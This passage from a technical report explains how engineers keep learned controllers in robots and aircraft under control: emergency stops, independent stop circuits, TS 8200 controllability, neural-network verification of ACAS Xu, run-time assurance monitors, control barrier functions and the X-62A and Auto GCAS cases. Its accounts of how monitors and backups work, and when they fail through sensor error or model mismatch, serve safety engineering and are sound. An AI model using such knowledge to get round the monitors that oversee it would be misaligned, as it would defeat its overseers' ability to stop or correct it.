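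Category 0 depends on little, but a motor without a brake coasts when it loses power, and a load on a vertical axis may fall. Category 1 avoids the coasting if the motor's electronics carry out the command to slow down, but a vertical load may still need a mechanical brake to hold it once the power is off. Werner and colleagues give the example of a sugar centrifuge whose drum weighs tons. If the drum becomes unbalanced, it must stop quickly before it breaks loose, but a defective drive could speed it up instead. With a timer that cuts power after a fixed delay, the drum could keep speeding up until the delay ended. The centrifuge therefore needs a monitor that compares the drum's actual deceleration with the planned deceleration and cuts the power as soon as they diverge.

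### How often a safety system may fail

Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems because they usually can't rely on someone pressing a stop button. Each system consists of sensors, a logic unit and a final device such as a valve, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. A typical one closes the feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes its limit.

IEC 61508, the general standard for such electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level, or SIL. The grade depends on how often the system fails to act when it should. For a system that has to act at most once a year, engineers use the probability of failure each time. For a busier system, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The instrument maker PR electronics gives these bands:

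| Level | Failures per demand (rarely needed) | Dangerous failures per hour (often needed) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At the weaker end of SIL 2, a frequently used system has one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a system with an excellent logic unit doesn't meet it if the valve sticks.

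People do badly on this scale. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in every ten demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this may improve to one in a hundred, the best value in the SIL 1 band. Even a conscientious operator watching a screen therefore can't provide SIL 3 protection.

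Engineers cannot calculate a learned component's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, they need about three million hours of realistic operation without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take 125 days to complete those hours, and retraining the network afterwards would put the result in doubt.

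### Why the stop must not depend on what it stops

Plants normally keep the safety system separate from the ordinary control system. One reason, according to guidance from the 61508 Association (2017), is to reduce common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables both systems. The tank whose controller and safety trip shared one level sensor was exposed to such a fault, and some arithmetic shows how much this sharing weakens protection.

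If faults in a controller endanger a plant once a year, and the safety trip independently fails once in every thousand demands, the plant can expect an accident about once in a thousand years. But if the controller and the trip share a sensor, and that sensor causes one in ten of the controller's dangerous faults, the trip can't detect those faults. The plant can then expect an accident about every ten years, a hundred times as often, even though every part of the trip works as well as before.

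Shared wiring, power supplies and maintenance staff can have the same effect. HSE recommends physical separation and, to guard against design mistakes, using different technology or software from different manufacturers. In robotics, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is independent of the control program and the application programs.

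An independent stop circuit is even more valuable when the controller contains a neural network, because nobody can list all the ways the network might fail. The circuit also stays the same when the company retrains the network, but engineers still have to check that the new version doesn't drive the robot faster than the brakes can handle.

Some manufacturers want to use machine learning in the safety function, for instance in a camera that recognises people and stops the machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, puts these products in its strictest group. That group covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. An independent body must assess them before sale. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must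 also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

"Self-evolving" is an awkward term for a network that came from machine learning but doesn't change in use. Such a network can still fail in ways nobody foresaw, so a cautious manufacturer would treat it as covered until the authorities or a court settle the question.

### How far a delivery robot travels before it stops

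A remote operator's stop command has to compete with the robot's speed. Suppose the grocery robot moves at 2 metres per second, slightly faster than a brisk walk, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes engage plus the distance it covers while braking:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The automatic system takes 0.2 seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes. The robot covers 0.4 metres in that time and another metre while braking, so it stops in 1.4 metres. If a remote operator needs a further 5 seconds to notice the danger, understand it and press the button, the robot covers 10 metres more and stops in 11.4 metres.

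Doubling the braking rate would shorten the longer stopping distance by only half a metre, because nearly all of it comes from the delay. Slowing down helps more, but it makes deliveries take longer. If a child stepped out 3 metres ahead, a robot that relied on its remote operator would have to be moving at about 0.56 metres per second to stop in time, and at that speed its deliveries would take more than three times as long. At full speed it would reach the child after 1.5 seconds, while the operator was still working out what was on the screen.

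These figures assume that the obstacle stands still. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 9.3 metres in the 6.2 seconds the operator's stop takes, so the operator would have to recognise the conflict when the two were almost 21 metres apart. For the automatic stop, the corresponding distance is 3.2 metres.

A stop may therefore depend on the remote operator only if the danger is visible from well beyond 11.4 metres or develops slowly. Examples are a street market on the usual route, a flooded underpass, or a robot that has begun to behave oddly. Anything that can appear a few metres ahead needs an automatic stop, because the process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it causes, is too short for even a reliable operator to respond.

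The operator's button is still useful because the sensor only detects objects at a certain distance. It can't recognise a funeral procession or a police officer waving the robot back. In those cases, a person who takes five seconds to respond and sometimes misses the problem is better than a fast sensor that always misses it.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

An emergency stop reduces risk only if the machine is safer at rest. ISO excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and these include some of the most important systems. An aircraft that shuts down its engines in flight loses thrust and has to descend. A ventilator that stops leaves a patient without air. If a power grid shuts down completely, hospitals switch to their generators and operators may need many hours to restart the grid.

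In these systems the function has to continue even when the controller can't be trusted. Designers usually provide a way to stop the suspect part and have something simpler do its work. An aircraft can switch automatically to a backup controller. A ventilator whose learned component adjusts the pressure breath by breath can return to fixed settings chosen by a doctor. If the whole device fails, an alarm alerts a nurse, who keeps the patient breathing by squeezing a bag by hand. Grid operators disconnect some customers to keep supply and demand balanced for the rest.

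Replacing a stop in this way makes a safety system harder to build. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones that must continue to keep a process safe, such as emergency cooling. Active protection needs electricity, water or compressed air, so these supplies become part of the safety system. The ventilator's battery therefore matters as much as its software, and staffing matters too, because a plan that relies on hand ventilation fails on a night shift with one nurse for twelve patients.

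The same machine can move between the two groups. The delivery robot is safer at rest on most parts of a pavement but not in the middle of a road, so under its fifth requirement it continues to the nearer kerb. Its designers need to list the safe states for different places, and the robot must be able to detect which place it is in.

### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

The older standards cover stopping in detail but offer little guidance on handing a working system from one controller to another. Such handovers are a main subject of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called TS 8200. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard.

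In TS 8200, controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller may be an authorised person or "another external agent", so a machine supervised only by other software could qualify. ISO/IEC therefore treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, for which the organisation that runs the system must still supply the people.

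In control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems, the same word has a different meaning. A system is controllable if some input can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. Suppose a linear system has *n* state variables, and its state *x* changes according to dx/dt = Ax + Bu under an input *u*. To test whether it is controllable, engineers place the matrices B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side and check that the result has *n* independent columns. For example, a robot on a straight pavement has two state variables, position and speed, and its input is acceleration. B is the column (0, 1) and AB is the column (1, 0). These columns are independent, so some pattern of accelerating and braking will take the robot to any position at any speed.

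This result doesn't show whether the operator can intervene. A sealed robot with no radio would pass the mathematical test, because its motor could take it anywhere, but it would fail both conditions in TS 8200. A robot whose operator has a live status display and a stop button has some controllability in the sense of TS 8200, but the operator can't use that button to send it to a chosen place.

A robot's sensor readings and internal values change continuously, so designers have to group them into a manageable number of named states, such as "waiting at kerb" or "crossing". ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations, and uncertain states count as unsafe.

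Safety and correct operation are separate questions. ISO/IEC gives the example of a lending system that wrongly blocks a loan because it has misjudged the risk. The system has failed, but it isn't in an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe while working correctly, as when a delivery robot follows its planned route exactly and drives into a crowd leaving a stadium. A display that showed only "operating normally" would hide the danger from the operator.

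Learned components make the list of states incomplete. Nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep neural network in advance, so ISO/IEC accepts that unidentified states can always exist. The operator's display will show a label for every situation, but the label may be wrong.

**Moving between states.** A controller's instruction, a condition inside the system, or an event outside it can trigger a transition between states. Some transitions include an unstable period of adjustment. For example, when a vehicle goes from low to high speed, its stability system has to adapt to greater air resistance. Designers should specify the acceptable target states in advance and test whether the system reaches them.

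If a transition fails, TS 8200 allows the system to return to its original state and either retry or stay there. This is reasonable for a server that fails to load an update, but it would be a bad rule for a robot that fails to stop, because its original state was driving. A stop therefore needs its own fallback, such as a separate brake. Some transitions also have irreversible side effects, which matters in factories where the machine cuts or heats its material.

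**Transferring control.** In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points, which are the parts of the interface where it can give commands, and another controller takes them over. Taking over may include a confirmation. The transfer changes only who can give commands, and the robot does nothing new until the new controller gives one. This outline comes from the definitions and introduction in ISO's free preview, which contains clauses 1 to 5 and the opening of clause 6. The detailed clauses on transfer, cost estimates, uncertainty and testing are available only in the paid document.

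The cost of control includes time, space, energy, materials and effects on the surroundings. The delivery robot's designer has to accept one of two drawbacks. If the robot keeps moving during a takeover that needs 5 seconds, it travels 10 metres along the pavement. If it stops first, it obstructs the pavement for as long as the operator needs to take over.

During a transfer of control, the system and the new controller may each be wrong about the situation. The robot's software might release the steering because it received a request while the operator is still waiting for a picture, so for a moment nobody is steering. In the opposite case, two controllers give conflicting commands. ISO/IEC advises designers to remove, minimise or mitigate such uncertainty. A robot could do this by keeping control until the operator has confirmed both the takeover and the current video, and by stopping itself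 if no confirmation arrives.

A system that loses its radio link enters what TS 8200 calls an out of control state, in which it can't receive or carry out instructions. Because an operator can't end this state with a command, the system has to leave it automatically.

**Verification and validation.** The contents list separates functional from non-functional testing of controllability and also includes validation after the fact. For the delivery robot, a functional test might send the stop command in every named state and check that the wheels stop. A non-functional test could measure how long the robot takes to stop when the mobile network is crowded. Validation would check whether five seconds suits the streets where the robot works, which can't be determined in a laboratory.

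TS 8200 gives engineers a useful vocabulary and a checklist, but its freely available clauses don't contain time limits or failure rates like those for safety instrumented systems, so a company could describe its system's states and control points carefully and still leave an operator 11.4 metres from a child.

### Interventions smaller than a stop

Operators also need ways to correct a machine without shutting it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that when restarting is slow and costly, people avoid the emergency stop and let a doubtful process continue. Some truck drivers switch off an automatic braking assistant because cars joining the motorway trigger it needlessly, and then forget to switch it on again.

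Herrmann proposes an intervention button that would suspend the assistant for a preset time and then switch it back on with a clear signal. An intervention interface is a set of such controls for temporary changes, together with the information people need to use them. Herrmann orders the possible interventions by how much planning they demand:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
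| 1 | Pauses the system | Automatic parking waits while children pass |
| 2 | Takes over in detail for a while | A driver steers past roadworks |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the current situation | A car drives more slowly through fine scenery |
| 4 | Makes a change to learn from its effect | A householder raises an alarm threshold to see whether false alarms stop |
| 5 | Makes a change for a future period | A gardener reduces watering for several days |
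| 6 | Changes several connected processes | A householder delays several appliances until the sun returns |

The levels come from a psychological theory of how people plan actions. Herrmann has not tested them in experiments and knows of no complete intervention interface to study. The order plausibly reflects how much planning an intervention takes, but it is a poor guide to urgency. Taking over the steering is only level 2, yet it may leave the driver less time to act than any higher-level intervention.

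Herrmann's pause also conflicts with the rules for emergency stops because it ends automatically, and an emergency stop must last until a person resets it. If a delivery robot pauses for thirty seconds to let a school class pass and the class takes forty, the robot will start moving among the last children unless its braking sensor stops it. The console therefore needs separate controls for the pause and the emergency stop, and the emergency stop must cancel any running timer.

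Frequent interventions are a sign that the design needs changing. If operators pause the robots outside the same school every afternoon, the company should take that street off the afternoon routes instead of relying on someone to press the button each day. Herrmann recommends recording interventions and the reasons for them to reveal such patterns, and suggests that the records could also help to retrain the system. Engineers would have to verify the retrained network before redeploying it.

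## Learned controllers in aircraft: proof before flight and limits during it

Testing alone cannot show that a learned component meets aviation's safety standard. Regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft only if it is "extremely improbable". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts this at one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion failure-free test hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Researchers have therefore tried to prove before flight how a network will behave, and to add simpler equipment that limits what it can do in the air.

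### A table that became a neural network

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft of a family of collision-avoidance systems called ACAS X. It tells an aircraft, the *ownship*, how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the *intruder*. Its designers did not begin with a neural network. They described encounters as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation, and stored the scores in a table. The table has seven inputs:

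- the distance to the intruder, ρ;
- the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, θ;
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, ψ;
- the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int;
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, τ;
- the previous advisory.

There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, and the other four are weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second, each to the left or right.

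*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a collision avoidance table that covers a grid of 120 million situations, with five scores for each. Even after its designers had thinned it by a factor of 180, the table filled more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers needed a table under about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures.

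The network did not copy the table exactly, however. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. With an ordinary training objective, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. An objective that penalised errors in the order more heavily raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. Engineers therefore had to re-establish for the network everything they had established about the table.

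### How Reluplex proves a property

Unlike a test, which checks one encounter, a proof can cover infinitely many. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a program that proves or refutes statements about a network. They tried it on a later version of ACAS Xu made up of 45 small networks. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and vertical timing, so it needs only the other five inputs. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

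One of the properties they checked is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the formula is:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⟹ s(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the four turn scores

Here s is the score, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Reluplex searches for an input that meets the conditions in the first line but violates the second. Any such input is a counterexample, and if Reluplex shows that none exists, the property holds.

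The search is hard because of the network's nodes, called rectified linear units or ReLUs. Each one passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. A toy network shows how a proof deals with them. Suppose its input x lies between −1 and 1, its output is y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each node can output anything from 0 to 1, so adding the two ranges only shows that y is at most 2. The prover then splits the problem into two cases:

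- If the first node is active, x is at least 0. The second node must then output 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the first node is inactive, x is at most 0. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for every input. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.5, the search would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.7.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these nodes, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, far too many to try. Once every node's state is known, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve them. Reluplex extends this method by letting nodes hold inconsistent values for a while and repairing them one by one. It splits a node into two cases only after several repairs have failed. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each node can take, as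 in the toy example, where fixing one node settled the other. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested, in a total of just under eight hours. It refuted another property by finding an input for which a network's advisory was inconsistent with the original table, and it ran out of time on a third property. The proofs are slightly uncertain because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the rounding errors did not guarantee a correct answer.

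### Proved advisories and unsafe encounters

The head-on property guarantees little about safety. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an ownship flying at 980 feet per second only about 22 feet sideways. If both aircraft are at the same height, a network that satisfies the property will advise a turn, but the two will still come dangerously close. To prevent this, the system has to give the right advisories much earlier, and a property of a single advisory does not cover them.

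An *open-loop* analysis examines a single output of the network. A *closed-loop* analysis follows the whole cycle, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network gives another advisory for the new situation. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) carried out a closed-loop analysis under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an ownship that followed each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

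They worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the dangerous states, in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.27 million small regions. For each region, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the danger. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid to keep the number of states manageable, and replayed any collision they found on the original networks without rounding.

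The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system. In one case the ownship was too slow to escape a fast intruder, even though it began turning as soon as the intruder came into range. In a second, more troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path, but the network turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship and the value of its bearing jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

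The proof succeeded for a narrower range of conditions. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs was safe in all 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes to check. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were converging vertically. Developers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that measure and still cause a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The result shows that correct advisories do not guarantee safe flight, but it is not evidence about ACAS Xu equipment in service, because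 these networks came from an early prototype.

### What verifiers can do now

Network verification has become much more powerful since then. Researchers measure progress at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where programs try to prove or refute given properties within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 programs. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had originally run for days without an answer, with a limit of less than two minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS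 Xu network.

Size is therefore no longer the main barrier, but some smaller networks remain difficult to verify. The winner settled 63 per cent of 60 problems that the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty. The two networks in that set also show that making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. They labelled about 42 per cent of the pictures correctly in one collection of small photographs. A verifier could also show that no tiny change to the pixels would alter the correct label for only about 28 per cent of the pictures.

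That kind of property covers only images close to one known picture. ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Recognising a runway in a picture and finding a good grip on a parcel have no complete specification for a verifier to check.

Closed-loop verification is possible for small systems. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines a controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety certificate in a single network, for tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12 problems. Companies also use verifiers on their own prototypes. Cofer (2023) reports that a verifier confirmed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but showed that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

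Verifiers can be wrong too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. The second-place program, which two researchers built in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, made no such errors. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require each positive answer to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

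### An untrusted controller with a trusted backup

Learned components also have difficulty meeting aviation software rules. Under the standard DO-178C, developers must show that software does what its requirements state and contains no unintended functions. They do this by tracing the code to the requirements and checking which parts of the code the tests have run. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aircraft-equipment maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) points out that nothing in a neural network's code can be traced to a designer's intention. Running every line of the code proves little, because the network's behaviour comes from its tuned values.

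Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove that the network has no unexpected behaviors. It treats the network as an untrusted primary controller and adds a run-time monitor and a trusted backup controller that does something simple and safe. A switching rule determines which controller is in charge.

In the Simplex architecture, the oldest common form, the monitor switches control from the primary controller to the backup. The standard ASTM F3269 sets out this approach for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods.

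As with an independent stop circuit, engineers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and backup again if the aircraft and the safety limits stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system and does not justify installing a primary controller that nobody trusts at all.

### Deriving a switching rule

The switching rule has to act before a limit is broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor must therefore keep the vehicle within its *safe set*, the states from which the backup can still prevent an accident.

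Suppose a learned controller is taxiing an aircraft towards a line that it must not cross. The aircraft is at distance d from the line and moving at speed v. Its brakes slow it at rate b, the network can accelerate it at a rate of up to a, and the monitor checks the situation every T seconds. If the monitor leaves the network in charge until the next check, the worst the network can do is accelerate throughout. The aircraft then travels vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it needs (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The monitor should therefore leave the network in charge only if

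d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

and otherwise apply the brakes at once. Each time the condition holds, the aircraft will reach the next check with enough room to stop, whatever the network does in between. If it starts with enough room, it never crosses the line.

At 10 metres per second, with a = 1 and b = 2 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the monitor must brake when the distance to the line falls below 32.7 metres. The braking distance from 10 metres per second is 25 metres, but a monitor that waited until then could brake too late. At 25.1 metres it would leave the network in control, and half a second later the aircraft could be 20 metres from the line and need almost 28 metres to stop.

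The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figures in it. On a wet surface that halves the braking rate, the aircraft could overrun the line by more than 27 metres even if the monitor followed its rule exactly. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues write that a large enough difference between the real system and its model invalidates the guarantee.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A safety filter instead changes the primary controller's command as little as it can while keeping the system safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which is positive when the system's state x is safely inside its limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. To qualify, the function must allow the controller, in every safe state, to choose some available command u for which

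ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions in place of multiplication by α.) Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As the boundary approaches it must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that starts with h = h₀ and always obeys the inequality keeps h at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

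For the taxiing aircraft, h can be the distance d to the line. If the aircraft follows speed commands accurately, h falls at speed v, so the inequality becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 0.2 per second, the filter allows 10 metres per second at 50 metres from the line, 5 at 25 metres and 1 at 5 metres, and passes on any slower command unchanged. The aircraft never has to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, the same limit as before. However, the filter begins to slow it at 50 metres, whereas the switching rule does not intervene until 32.7. A designer can delay the intervention by choosing an h that accounts for braking distance.

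*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and applies it to car safety systems and to a robot walking across stepping stones. Finding a suitable barrier function h is the hard part, because the designer must know how the machine moves and express the danger as a function of its state.

### Learned taxiing

Boeing developed an experimental network that finds the centreline of a runway in camera images so that an aircraft can steer along it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the network for weaknesses in a flight simulator (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). They generated varied runway scenes, recorded the aircraft's failures, and used them to retrain the network. Retraining removed several failures and improved overall performance, but this kind of search cannot show that none are left.

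Collins Aerospace put a neural network for taxiing inside a run-time assurance system. Separate monitors estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The system uses whichever estimate it rates most reliable. It then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or stop, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked immediately.

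To test this, the Collins engineers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning pictures and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is good evidence for the approach because the monitors contained no information about shadows or times of day. They only had to detect that the aircraft was leaving the centreline, whatever caused the network's error.

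Boeing later tested learned taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan. The test was part of a joint project with the European regulator to work out what the rules for such systems should require (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*).

### Safety pilots on the X-62A

Learned controllers have also flown a fighter, the X-62A or VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA (2023), the American defence research agency, reported that four teams had flown different AI algorithms on it, with a safety pilot on board to take control if something went wrong. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

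Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two people in the cockpit monitored the aircraft's systems, switched between AI agents to compare them, and never had to take over the flying. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently. It says the high risk and the lack of independent control had previously ruled out machine learning in flight. The command to disengage, like an emergency stop on a factory machine, must not depend on the software it is meant to stop.

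The flights showed that the arrangement was practical, but they gave little evidence of how often a pilot would need to take over. Even if the chance of a takeover had been as high as 13 per cent per flight, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without one. Test pilots expecting trouble also watch more closely than ordinary crews would on their thousandth flight. The officials in charge would not say how many dogfights the AI had won.

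### When the machine overrides the pilot

The pilot is the untrusted primary controller in the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When almost no room is left for the manoeuvre, the system takes over and performs it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, less than two years after the Air Force began to install Auto GCAS. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned the student to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings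 level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. At its earlier rate of descent, the aircraft would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds. The instructor was alert, understood the danger and had authority over the student, but could not operate the controls of the student's aircraft.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements. It must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then prevent a collision. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system pulled up whenever the ground was close, it would spoil legitimate manoeuvres and pilots would switch it off, as some truck drivers do with their braking assistants. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have acted. It then recovers the aircraft without any input from the pilot, who may be unconscious, but a conscious pilot can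 override the recovery from the control stick. A pilot who is awake but mistaken can therefore override a recovery that was needed.

### Bad sensors and needless stops

A monitor's accuracy is limited by the information it receives. The inertial monitor in the Collins system calculates position from acceleration, so an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to a position error of 18 metres in one minute. That is most of the distance from the centreline to the edge of a typical large runway. Collins therefore uses this monitor only when the others are unavailable, and starts it from their best estimate. Using several kinds of sensor makes common-cause failures rarer, but fog can still cause the conventional image-processing program and the network to fail together.

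Engineers can allow for a known sensor error by adding it to the safety margin, but a larger margin causes more interventions when nothing is wrong. Suppose a network steers dangerously once in 10,000 taxi runs, and its monitor catches every such case but also halts the aircraft wrongly once in 200 runs. The crew will then see 50 needless stops for each useful one. These stops can be dangerous, because an aircraft stopped on a runway may block another that is about to land. Collins added the slow command for this reason. A slower aircraft needs less room to stop, and the network and the monitors have more time to improve their estimates before the system has to halt.

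Cofer has a more basic doubt about whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because the limit is the edge of the pavement and the backup is a brake. Collision avoidance in the air is much harder because an aircraft cannot stop and wait. The backup needs an escape manoeuvre that avoids moving traffic, which is the problem ACAS Xu was meant to solve.

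### What the regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had only proposals for learned components when it described its approach to other authorities in September 2026. In EASA (2026), the agency sorts AI systems by their relation to the people who use them:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with users or any link to decisions |
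| 1 | Assists a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, where EASA says the user may be remote or absent during the operation.

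EASA wants evidence in proportion to the risk. An applicant has to define where and for what the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, test how the network performs on unfamiliar inputs, and monitor the system in service. The agency also states that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because that person needs training, usable alerts, a way to override the system, and a role they can realistically perform when something goes wrong.

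The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes components whose training ends before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, and it favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk applications. Makers of unmanned aircraft hope that run-time assurance will let them go further. In 2020 Cofer described the aim of ASTM F3269 as persuading the FAA that approved monitors would let a company improve its learned software without recertifying the whole aircraft. Logan (2025), writing for Shield AI, reports that the company, whose algorithms were among those flown on the X-62A, is building a system with several monitors to the 2021 version of the standard. If a regulator accepts this approach, most of the safety case will rest on the monitors, the backup and the sensors that feed them, and an applicant will have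 to prove those to the standard that the network cannot meet.

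## Driverless cars: the safety driver and the remote assistant

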